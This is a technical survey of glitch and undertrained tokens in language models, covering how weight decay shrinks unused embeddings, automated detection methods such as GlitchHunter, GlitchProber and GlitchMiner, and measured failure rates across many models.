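Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of text and works out, for every weight, which change would increase the model's error and how steeply. This is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Most developers use a procedure called AdamW, which also applies weight decay: it multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one, to keep weights from growing too large. For a token's embedding e, one step is

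e_new = (1 − ηλ) e − η g

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and g is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it.

If a token is absent from a batch, changing its embedding would not change the error, so the embedding's gradient is zero. If the token never occurs at all, only weight decay changes its embedding. After T steps, the embedding has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its starting length. With a learning rate η of 0.0003, a decay λ of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, this is 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%. Another 100,000 steps would leave about 0.25%.

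Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested this prediction on OLMoE, a model with public training data. According to *OLMoE* (2024), the model's developers applied decay to every weight for simplicity, because exempting the embeddings made little difference to performance. The learning rate changed during the run, so Liu and colleagues multiplied the shrinkage factors for each step and calculated that an unused embedding should have shrunk by a factor of about e²⁶ to e²⁷. They found 251 embeddings close to zero, and 250 of these had almost the same length, between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², as the formula predicts.

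None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample covers about 0.007% of the training run, so it could easily miss a token that occurred a few thousand times. The embedding lengths are better evidence, because even one appearance late in training would have left an embedding far longer than 10⁻¹².

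### Why unused unembeddings drift together

An unembedding receives a gradient at every position in the text, whether or not its token occurs there. Suppose the network has computed the vector h and the correct next token is t. The error is −log p(t), and differentiating it with respect to the unembedding uᵢ gives

- p(i) h for every incorrect token i
- (p(t) − 1) h for the correct token t

Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's unembedding moves towards h, and every other token's unembedding moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. A token that never occurs in the training data is never the correct token, so its unembedding only moves away.

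These pushes add up because the vectors h tend to point in one general direction. If h is (3, 1) at one position and (3, −1) at the next, and an unused token has probability 0.01 at both, then the two pushes, ignoring the learning rate, are (−0.03, −0.01) and (−0.03, 0.01). They add to (−0.06, 0) because only the second coordinates cancel. Other unused tokens are pushed in the same directions, so they end up near one another, where the model can give all of them very low scores at once.

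The drift continues even though the pushes get weaker as the token's probability falls. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) explain why in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Adam, the procedure that AdamW extends, divides each step by the typical size of the recent gradients for that weight, which enlarges the steps for rare tokens because their gradients are small. The movements of all the unembeddings would sum to zero under plain gradient descent, but with Adam they don't, so their average shifts. Researchers first thought that embeddings occupied a narrow cone, but later found that they spread almost evenly around a centre that has moved away from zero (*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, 2026).

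### Tied tables and missing decay

In a tied model, which uses one table for both input and output embeddings, the output side updates an unused token's vector at every training step, so the vector does not shrink to zero. Liu and colleagues looked for embeddings shorter than 10⁻⁶ in 291 published model repositories, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such embeddings in none of the 101 tied models but in 67 of the 190 untied ones. The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models and the marker that opens a user's turn in Kimi-Linear.

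A developer who examined only the lengths of the unembeddings would miss most of these tokens, because those lengths look normal. In a sample of 979, 92% had an unembedding at least 0.3 times as long as the median for their model.

Near-zero embeddings can also disrupt later training. In models that replace some or all attention layers with gated recurrent layers, one such token can produce gradients more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than normal. When the training program squares the gradients to measure their total size, the result is too large to store and becomes infinity. The program then divides every gradient by infinity, which sets them all to zero, so the model learns nothing from the batch and no error message appears. When Liu and colleagues continued training a Nemotron model on Telugu text, this happened on about 20% of steps. The text should have repaired the near-zero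 embeddings, but they stayed frozen.

Not every model applies weight decay to unused embeddings. The OLMo 2 developers turned it off for all embeddings because it made them so small that training became less stable (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that the current batch uses. In both cases, an unused embedding keeps roughly its initial length, which is usually small but not close to zero.

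| Set-up | Unused token's embedding | Unused token's unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables, decay on all weights | Shrinks towards zero | Drifts with the other unused ones |
| Separate tables, no decay on unused embeddings | Stays near its starting length | Drifts with the other unused ones |
| One tied table | Drifts with the other unused ones | The same vector |

Without weight decay, rare tokens can even have longer vectors than common ones. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained small GPT-2-style models with standard Adam and no weight decay on the embeddings. The correlation between token frequency and vector length ranged from −0.47 to −0.66. This may be why the odd tokens of the largest GPT-2 lie unusually far from the centre of the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that such embeddings stayed near their random starting values. That could be true of GPT-J, which has separate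 input and output tables, but GPT-2 uses one table for both, so training moved every vector in it.

### Land and Bartolo's method

Land and Bartolo used these effects to develop the first automated search for undertrained tokens that works across many models. Most later work on the subject builds on this search, which has three steps.

1. **Check the tokenizer.** The program turns each vocabulary entry into text and tokenizes that text again. If the original entry does not come back, ordinary text cannot produce it, and the program sets it aside as unreachable. It also sets aside entries that hold only part of a character, because they are hard to put in a test prompt.
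2. **Score the remaining tokens.** For untied models the score is the length of the embedding, and a low score is suspicious. For tied models, a person first supplies some entries known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders. The program averages their vectors into a reference vector r and gives each token the score 1 − (u · r) / (|u| |r|). This is 0 if the token's vector u points the same way as r, and 1 if the two are at right angles.
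3. **Verify the most suspicious 2% by prompting.** Three prompts make the token very easy to predict, for instance by showing about twenty examples of a device that copies its input. The program records the highest probability the model ever gives the token over the first three tokens of each reply. If that is below 1%, the token counts as confirmed.

The third step takes far more compute than the second because it runs the model several times per token. Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo v1.7 to see how many failures the 2% limit misses. The model failed on 191 tokens, 175 of which were among the 993 most suspicious. Testing only that 2% would therefore have found 92% of the failures, and the model was more than 500 times as likely to fail on one of those tokens as on any other. The scores also correlated with how often each token occurred in OLMo's training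 data, across the whole range from unused tokens to the most common ones.

The choice of version of the score makes little difference. For OLMo, five versions each led to between 175 and 179 confirmed undertrained tokens. In other models, correcting for the shift common to all the vectors made no consistent difference.

The results vary widely between models:

| Model | Tied | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
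|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | No | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | Yes | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| StarCoder2 15B | No | 128 / 968 | 0.26% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | No | 53 / 637 | 0.17% |
| Command R | Yes | 306 / 5,012 | 0.12% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Command R+ | Yes | 75 / 5,012 | 0.03% |
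| Jamba v0.1 | No | 6 / 1,280 | 0.01% |

Qwen and Llama 3 both extended the vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-4, so they inherited its rare strings and added their own. Qwen's additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. For Qwen, 83% of the tested tokens failed, which suggests that the 2% limit left other undertrained tokens untested.

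Models that share a tokenizer can have very different numbers of confirmed undertrained tokens. Gemma 2B has almost four times as many as Gemma 7B, and Command R has four times as many as the larger Command R+. Larger models may be better at copying a token they have hardly seen, in which case the verification step partly measures copying ability. But the largest GPT-2 and Llama 2 models have slightly more confirmed tokens than the smaller versions, so size isn't the whole explanation.

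Land and Bartolo acknowledge that prompts and scores sometimes disagree, and that the score is sometimes the better guide. Jamba's start-of-text marker was in the training data, but it fails verification because the model assigns it a probability of about 10⁻⁸ when prompted to repeat it. A model with a strong bias towards English may fail the test by translating a foreign word instead of copying it. A token can also pass these very repetitive prompts and still cause errors in normal use.

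### Closed models and later uses

The method needs the weights, but its results carry over to some closed models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the vocabulary that Qwen and Llama 3 extended, so Land and Bartolo already had a list of tokens that might be undertrained in them. They put these tokens in passwords and asked each model to reformat a Python list of the passwords without changing any. All of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens. Mistral's "medium" model failed on tokens that are undertrained in Llama 2, which supports earlier reports that it was derived from Llama 2.

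Later researchers use the method, or parts of it, as a standard tool. Liu and colleagues used its first step to exclude vocabulary entries that text cannot produce. Chizhov and colleagues used the whole procedure to compare ways of building tokenizers for program code. They trained a small model with each tokenizer, reserving three tokens that never occur in training so that the reference vector would be reliable. With ordinary byte-pair encoding, 640 of the 646 tested tokens failed verification, compared with 44 for their best alternative. When they removed tokens from the ordinary tokenizer, starting with the most suspect, the first 2,000 removals did not increase the number of tokens needed to encode text. This independently confirms that the scores identify entries of little use. The same scores could also be used to audit a model before release.

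### What the weights of gpt-oss reveal

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. They share a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries with GPT-4o and GPT-5, so their weights give indirect evidence about tokens in OpenAI's closed models.

The embeddings of about 936 tokens form a separate cluster with lengths of around 2, while the longest embeddings exceed 240. Nearly all the tokens in the cluster should not appear in text, such as reserved markers and the bytes F5 to FF. One exception is a five-byte sequence that may combine two Chinese characters in different encodings. The obvious explanation is that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay shrank their embeddings.

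The cluster alone can't show how many steps training took, because the decay formula links the number of steps to an embedding's starting length as well as its final length, and the starting length is unknown. Each embedding has 2,880 coordinates. If they began with a typical size of 1, the embedding started about 54 units long and decay has removed 96% of its length. If they began with a typical size of 0.037, the embedding started at its current length of 2 units and has not shrunk at all.

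More surprisingly, Chinese spam phrases from gambling and pornography sites have some of the longest embeddings of any tokens outside English, at around 200. So do many words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus with few speakers. Long embeddings suggest that the tokens did occur in training. If OpenAI had filtered out all the spam after building the vocabulary, the spam tokens should be in the short cluster.

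An independent researcher checked this by asking OpenAI's models to translate the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name their language, four times for each token. GPT-5 answered correctly every time for 18 of the 49 tokens with published results, and never for 19. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, answered correctly every time, so the phrases are not hard to translate. GPT-5 also gave part of the meaning of a token that translates roughly as "watch explicit videos for free". Because each phrase is a single token, a model could hardly translate one that was absent from its training data, so GPT-5's training data included at least some of them.

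The inference is weaker in reverse. A failed translation might mean that the token was absent from training, but the tokens GPT-5 failed on also have long embeddings in gpt-oss. They may have occurred a few times in text that gave no clue to their meaning, such as the lists of blocked phrases that some programmers publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. The number of GitHub search results for a token does correlate with the number of correct answers, but only moderately (0.448), and phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too.

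GPT-5's errors show the same partial knowledge as DeepSeek's. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India, so it had learned roughly what the token meant but not which language it belonged to.

Critics of this analysis point out that the length of an embedding has several causes. The argument about unused tokens assumes that the two tables are separate and that OpenAI applied decay to the embeddings. Among English tokens, the longest embeddings belong to both very common words and words typical of reasoning about code, including " accordingly", " code" and "ocode", the second half of "pseudocode". Training on coding problems may have come last, while decay slightly shrank everything else, or such training may make unusually large updates. The lengths alone are not enough to tell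 which explanation is right. They are convincing evidence about the 936 short embeddings, because known unused tokens are among them, but for the rest of the vocabulary they only suggest which tokens to test.

### Where glitch tokens lie among the others

The position of a token's vector among all the others might seem a more direct clue than its length. Rumbelow and Watkins found their odd tokens near the centre of GPT-J's vocabulary, and there is a simple reason why a token there would be hard to output. Suppose the unembedding u₀ lies inside the cloud formed by the others, so that it is a weighted average u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, with positive weights that sum to 1. Its score is then

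u₀ · h = a₁(u₁ · h) + … + aₙ(uₙ · h)

An average cannot exceed its largest input, so some other token always scores at least as high as the inner token. At temperature zero, the model will practically never output the inner token, whatever the rest of the network does.

One way to look for such tokens is to draw random vectors h and record which token scores highest for each. In a test on GPT-J with three million random vectors, 510 of the 50,257 tokens never scored highest. These included 85 of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins judged "truly weird". When the tokens' own vectors were replaced with the same number of random ones, each scored highest at least 16 times, so the result is not due to chance.

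But the other 48 weird tokens did come first at least once, so they do not lie inside the cloud. And 72 of the first 93 vocabulary entries, all ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, never came first, although GPT-J can write them. Real values of h are far from random, so a token that never came first for three million random values may still come first for real ones. A central position therefore explains at most some glitch tokens, and it does not distinguish them from common characters.

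Other known glitch tokens are not always outliers. The token " petertodd" is among the 100 closest to the centre in GPT-J but at an ordinary distance in two GPT-2 models. The token " gmaxwell", also the name of a Bitcoin developer, glitched in GPT-3 too but is not among GPT-J's most central tokens, though GPT-3's embeddings may differ from GPT-J's.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined how embeddings are arranged around each token. Many theories about language models assume that embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat from close up. On a flat sheet, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r², and in a solid block as r³. The slope of a plot of this count against r on logarithmic scales gives the local dimension. On a smooth enough manifold, the slope stays the same over short distances,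 so a sudden change indicates a corner, a pinch or very sharp curvature.

Robinson and colleagues ran this test on every token in four models, with a strict threshold for significance. The manifold assumption failed at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B, or about 0.1% of each vocabulary. Mistral and Llemma have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens, so irregularity depends on training and not just on the vocabulary.

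They argue that prompts with such tokens will produce less stable answers, and prove that under certain conditions the irregularities carry through to the model's output. A conference poster on the same work by Dey and Chiang (2025) suggests that this may explain glitch tokens. The paper does not test the idea by prompting the models, and the irregular tokens fit it only partly. Pythia's are nearly all meaningless fragments, as expected of undertrained tokens. But the irregular tokens also include common words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", which must have occurred often in training. An irregular neighbourhood may therefore result from a token's multiple meanings as easily as from undertraining.

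### Decomposing the output matrix

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* instead looks for patterns in the whole table of unembeddings. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix they account for. Every token gets a score for each direction. The study lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the top 30 directions in three models.

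In gpt-oss-120b, the first direction groups punctuation and common function words, and later ones group software terms or Chinese characters. In Gemma 2 2B, the leading direction groups English words spelled with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several of the tightest groups consist of Korean characters. The study concludes that these groups reflect text that was especially common in training, and infers from the long-s words that Google trained Gemma on many digitised old books.

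That conclusion is doubtful for the tightest groups. Training pushes unused tokens in a common direction, so a large set of undertrained tokens would also form a compact cluster. Land and Bartolo found many tokens with the long s among the undertrained entries of the first Gemma models, and rare Korean characters among those of an earlier Qwen model. The groups may therefore consist of tokens that were common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's. Comparing them with entries known to be unused would help settle the question. The objection is weaker for the looser groups, such as the ethically troubling ones in Qwen, because their vectors do not point in a common direction.

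The study also proposes finding glitch tokens with a score that adds up the sizes of a token's contributions to all the directions. This is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of the token's unembedding after a rotation, so the score is another measure of the unembedding's length. It flags between 2% and 5% of each vocabulary, but the study did not prompt the models to check how many of these tokens misbehave.

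In gpt-oss-120b, reserved entries have the lowest scores, followed by tokens from Chinese lottery spam. Tokens from the same kind of spam have some of the longest input embeddings, so the two tables suggest opposite conclusions about how much training these tokens received. Both results could come from a handful of appearances in the training data. Adam enlarges the updates of rare embeddings, so a few appearances might be enough to make an embedding long. On the output side, such a token would have been the correct prediction only a few times and an incorrect one at every other position, which could explain its low score.

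The decomposition also resolves part of the objection to the gpt-oss analysis. No row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value, which is about 22 for gpt-oss-120b's output matrix. The longest input embeddings exceed 240, so the input and output matrices must be separate. It remains unknown whether OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings.

Finally, the study compares models before and after post-training. Gemma's groups of tokens stayed the same, and the measure of how tightly each group clusters changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, some groups of punctuation turned into groups of words, but the troubling groups remained. At least in Gemma, pre-training almost entirely determines the structure of the output table. Inspecting the table can reveal tokens that received too little pre-training, but it would not reveal a kind of request that post-training never covered.

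## Testing every token by behaviour

To test directly how a model handles a token, most researchers ask the model to repeat the token, and some also ask it to spell the token or count its characters. The token's vectors can show that it was barely trained, but not how the model will respond to it. The tests don't require access to the weights, so they work on closed models. They catch tokens that fail for any reason, not only because they were rare in the training data.

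Testing every token is also slow. For *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) timed full tests of five open models, which took an average of nearly 27 hours per model on two A100 graphics processors. Much of the research has therefore tried to predict which tokens will fail, so that fewer need to be tested.

### Clusters of embeddings: GlitchHunter

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, made the first broad survey of glitch tokens. They tested seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. These models use three vocabularies, with 182,517 tokens in total. Each prompt gave a few worked examples, such as "Hello" and "H-e-l-l-o", then asked the model to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens or state its length. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.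 They found 7,895 glitch tokens, 4.3% of the total.

Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into five kinds: misspellings, unrelated answers, random characters, repetitions of the question, and statements that the model could not do the task. On the repetition task, random characters made up 72% of GPT-4's wrong answers, mostly in response to tokens that contain only punctuation. Without a limit on length, replies to glitch tokens averaged about 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

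The embeddings of the glitch tokens tended to lie close together. GlitchHunter uses this to narrow the search.

1. It builds a graph that links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours. A link to a neighbour at distance d has the weight exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ), where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σ controls how fast the weight falls. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a weight of 1.
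2. It divides the graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.
3. It tests a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster and discards the clusters in which none of them fails.
4. It rebuilds the graph from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until no more clusters drop out. The tokens that remain are its output.

Li and colleagues evaluated GlitchHunter on eight open models, including two versions of GPT-2 and two of the Chinese model ChatGLM. On average, 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (precision), and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (recall). It took between 41 and 124 minutes per model, while testing every token took between 237 and 644 minutes.

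The precision is surprisingly high for this procedure. A cluster survives if a single tested token fails, and the published pseudocode outputs every token in the surviving clusters, although it never tests most of those tokens individually. The precision could be this high if the surviving clusters consisted almost entirely of glitch tokens. A final test of each remaining token would also explain it, but the pseudocode contains no such step.

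### Activity inside the network: GlitchProber

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of glitch tokens in the network's activity instead of the embeddings. They defined a glitch token as one the model failed to repeat when asked to in a single prompt with no examples. The chat version of Llama 2 7B failed on 6,425 of its 32,000 tokens.

The researchers then recorded attention weights and MLP activity while the model read each prompt. Attention weights determine how much each position draws on earlier positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are the parts of each layer that process every position separately. Normal tokens produced fairly similar MLP activity, so their points clustered on a plot, but the points for glitch tokens lay far apart. In Llama 2, the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, close to the output.

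GlitchProber's detector turns this difference into a classifier.

1. It picks 10% of the vocabulary at random and runs the repetition test on those tokens, which labels each as normal or glitchy.
2. It records the attention weights and MLP activity for the same tokens in selected later layers, and compresses each record to 75 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
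3. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, on these numbers and labels.
4. It runs the model once on each remaining token and classifies the result. If the classifier predicts a glitch, the program runs the repetition test to check.

The model generates no text in the third step and generates a reply only for suspicious tokens in the fourth. On Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B, Gemma 2B and Yi 6B, this cut the average time to 89 minutes, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter on the same models.

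The reported precision of 100% is little evidence of the classifier's accuracy, because the final check applies the same test that defines a glitch token and so removes every false alarm. Without this check, the average F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), drops to about 0.52. Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.86 for the full detector in the abstract and in a table comparing versions of the method, but 0.78, with a recall of 64.47%, in the main comparison with other detectors. They do not explain the difference.

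Either way, the detector misses a substantial share of the glitch tokens. Labelling more tokens doesn't help much. When it directly tested a random 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary, it found only 78% of the glitch tokens, about 8 percentage points more than the random testing alone should find.

### Looking for uncertainty: GlitchMiner

GlitchMiner needs no labelled examples. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, start from the idea that a model will be unsure what to write when asked to repeat a token it doesn't understand. Their prompt contains the request and the beginning of the reply, up to the point where the token should come. The program then measures the entropy of the model's prediction:

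H(t) = − Σᵥ P(v | h(t)) log P(v | h(t))

Here t is the token under test, h(t) is the network's internal state after the prompt, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, if the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives all four 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39.

The aim is to choose, from the tokens not yet tested, the batch 𝓑 with the highest total entropy:

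𝓑 = arg max Σ H(t), summed over the tokens t in the batch

Calculating H for every token would require running the model on the whole vocabulary, which is the work the search is supposed to avoid. GlitchMiner therefore estimates it. It starts from a token t₀, calculates the true entropy there, and works out the gradient, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly in each direction. For a nearby token t with embedding eₜ, the estimate is

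Ĥ(t) = H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − eₜ₀)

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, t₀ were at (1, 2) with an entropy of 1.4, and the gradient were (0.5, −0.2). A neighbour at (1.4, 1.5) would have an estimated entropy of 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 1.7. Another at (0.8, 2.5) would have 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, so the program would rank the first neighbour higher.

In a real search step, GlitchMiner makes this estimate for the 32 nearest untested neighbours of t₀ and selects the eight with the highest estimates. It then runs the model on those eight to get their true entropies and check whether they are glitch tokens. The one with the highest true entropy becomes the next t₀. Using only close neighbours matters because the estimate treats entropy as changing linearly, which is a reasonable approximation only over short distances.

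GlitchMiner treats high-entropy tokens as candidates and confirms one as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. One prompt is GlitchMiner's own, and the other two come from GlitchHunter and from Land and Bartolo. Across ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitch tokens, and 980 of the first 2,000. These figures are about 10% higher than those of the earlier methods. The yield falls quickly as the search goes on, with only 368 glitch tokens on average in the second 1,000.

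GlitchMiner is only partly driven by behaviour, because it uses embeddings to decide which tokens are neighbours. It would probably work less well if glitch tokens were spread evenly among the others. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) presented it at the AAAI conference as driven by behaviour, in contrast to detectors that rely on patterns in the embeddings or internal activity.

Entropy also misses errors that a model makes with certainty. ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", so a token like this would have low entropy and the search would tend to test it late. The search should be better at finding tokens with unstable answers, such as " guiActiveUn".

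### Three questions for every entry: GlitchQuiz

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* as a way to test models for weaknesses. It is inspired by how people learn a language. It keeps GlitchHunter's three tasks but uses more varied prompts, and they report that it detects glitch tokens better than earlier methods.

Tang and colleagues, much the same team, used these tasks in *GlitchPatch*, published in October 2026, which contains the most recent figures for whole vocabularies. They tested every vocabulary entry of ten models. Each model could generate up to 64 tokens, always taking the most probable next one. The reply had to match the token byte for byte in the repetition task, list its characters in the right order in the spelling task, and give the correct number of characters in the length task. If a token held only part of a character,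 the model had to list or count bytes instead.

A token that failed at least one task counted as a glitch token. The last two columns of the table below come from a sensitivity analysis that narrows this definition.

| Model | Vocabulary | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary | Share that fails repetition | Glitch tokens that fail only the length task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.50% | 9.6% | 29.5% |
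| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.42% | 9.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.17% | 9.1% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 20,426 | 15.80% | 8.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 248,320 | 35,261 | 14.20% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.75% | 8.3% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 | 13.20% | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 248,320 | 31,040 | 12.50% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
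| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.38% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.86% | 6.8% | 19.5% |

Mistral has the smallest vocabulary and the highest share of glitch tokens, so large vocabularies are not the main cause of them. Tang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to vocabulary size, the coverage of the training data and how developers built the tokenizers. They did not measure the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

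### Why the shares are so high

These shares are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1%, and the counts for Llama 2 7B show how much the result depends on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 undertrained tokens in the model, whereas Li and colleagues' scores imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in the chat version, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425. Post-training can hardly have created thousands of undertrained tokens, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

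The highest count, 6,425, came from a single repetition prompt, and the count of about 2,300 came from three tasks that also included repetition. The main visible difference is that Li and colleagues' prompts gave examples. Many of the 6,425 failures may therefore have occurred because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of reply it called for. The choice of test also affects detectors' scores. GlitchHunter found 65% of Llama 2 7B's glitch tokens by its own definition, but only 30% by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

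Land and Bartolo also set a much lower pass mark, a probability of 1%, than the *GlitchPatch* study, which requires the model to write the token exactly. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 60%, the token passes Land and Bartolo's test but fails the exact match. A literal exact match would even fail a reply that drops the space at the start of a token. Land and Bartolo's 2% limit on prompting explains little of the gap in failure rates, because even in their full test of OLMo v1.7, just 0.4% of tokens failed.

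The number of tokens a study flags also depends on how it combines its tests. Suppose a model makes random slips on 5% of tokens in each of three tests. A rule that flags a token for failing any test will flag 1 − 0.95³ of the vocabulary, or about 14%. GlitchMiner's rule, under which a token must fail every test, will flag 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Real failures are not independent, so the actual gap is smaller, but adding tests still tends to increase mistaken flags under the first rule and reduce them under GlitchMiner's.

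Tang and colleagues' normal and glitch tokens add up to the full vocabulary, so their counts also include placeholders and parts of characters, which Land and Bartolo set aside. A model is unlikely to list the bytes of an incomplete character reliably.

### Spelling and counting

A model can fail to spell a token or count its letters even if the token was common in training. If "hierarchy" is a single token, the model receives only an ID number, which contains no information about the letters. It has to learn the spelling from text that happens to show it, such as typing errors, rhymes or lists of letters. It could learn a word's meaning from a million sentences without learning how many letters the word has. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", though its training data probably contained the word.

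Without the spelling and length tasks, the ten models' glitch rates fall to between 6.8% and 9.6%. Some of the excluded failures seem to reflect a model's general ability. Llama 3.1 70B failed the repetition task on 14% fewer tokens than Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary. The number of tokens that the model could repeat but failed to spell or count was 43% lower, at 5,829 compared with 10,293. For the larger of the two Gemma 4 models, the reductions were 7% and 42%. These comparisons show that results on the spelling and length tasks depend much more on model size than results on the repetition task do. Training coverage may still play a role, because a larger model might learn a token's spelling from fewer examples.

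Two models of the same family can also fail on different tokens. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and 13B had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a reported similarity of 34%, even though the models share a vocabulary and training data. If rarity in the data were the main cause, the two sets of glitch tokens should be much more alike.

More direct evidence comes from how often the flagged tokens occur in text. Li and colleagues counted them in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, where they made up 2.1% to 3.4% of all tokens on average. Vicuna's roughly 1,560 glitch tokens occurred about 19 million times in a collection of 492 million tokens, an average of some 12,000 times each. A few very common tokens may account for most of those occurrences, but Vicuna's list must still include tokens that are common in ordinary text.

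The glitch tokens in the *GlitchPatch* study seem to be rarer. Across the ten models, only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. If glitch tokens made up 2% of running text, a question of 50 tokens would contain at least one about 64% of the time. The low share supports Tang and colleagues' view that something about the particular tokens causes the failures. But most of these vocabularies cover many languages, and the benchmarks consist of English questions and program code, so even a common Thai or Russian token would rarely occur in them.

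The repetition task also produces false alarms. Llama 2 13B changed the German word "wurden" ("became" or "were") to "werden", another form of the same verb, which suggests a mistake with a familiar word. GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word because it had recognised the word's meaning. Li and colleagues list this refusal among the symptoms of glitch tokens, although their own definition excludes refusals on safety grounds.

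### Failures in practical tasks

These tests are artificial, since few people ask a chatbot to repeat an isolated fragment of text. Tang and colleagues therefore checked whether the same tokens cause trouble in more realistic work. They drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models and used every token in three tasks:

- answering a question about something whose name contains the token
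- copying a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly
- completing a computer program that uses the token as the name of a variable or function

Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged whether the answers to the questions were relevant, and agreed with people on 94% of a sample of 50. The five models gave relevant answers 43.7% of the time, copied 39.5% of the sentences correctly and used 52.6% of the names in programs correctly. On average, 70.7% of the tokens failed at least one task, with a range from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for Gemma 4 E4B.

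For example, a model describes a library of icons for websites when asked about "fort awesome", written as two words. It describes a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token in its vocabulary. The second answer is fluent and gives the user no sign that the model has misread the name.

A token that fails one task often fails another. If success on each task were independent of the others, about 9% of the tokens (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526) would pass all three, but 29.3% did. The other 70.7% failed at least one task, which is not far above the 60.5% that failed copying. Some of the failing tokens may have long or unusual spellings that would cause trouble in any form.

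The 70.7% figure is hard to interpret because Tang and colleagues give no matching figure for normal tokens, and models sometimes miscopy ordinary sentences and answer ordinary questions badly too. The best substitute is a repair experiment that gave the models the same text encoded as different tokens. Mean accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the original tokens caused a large part of the failures, though not necessarily all of them.

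The errors also seem to be mostly limited to the token itself. In another test, three models answered questions about the other words in sentences that contained a glitch token, and they were right 89.4% of the time. When Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens in 489 benchmark questions, only seven results changed, five for the better and two for the worse. Glitch tokens often cause errors when the answer depends on them, but most benchmark answers don't depend on them.

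### Choosing a definition

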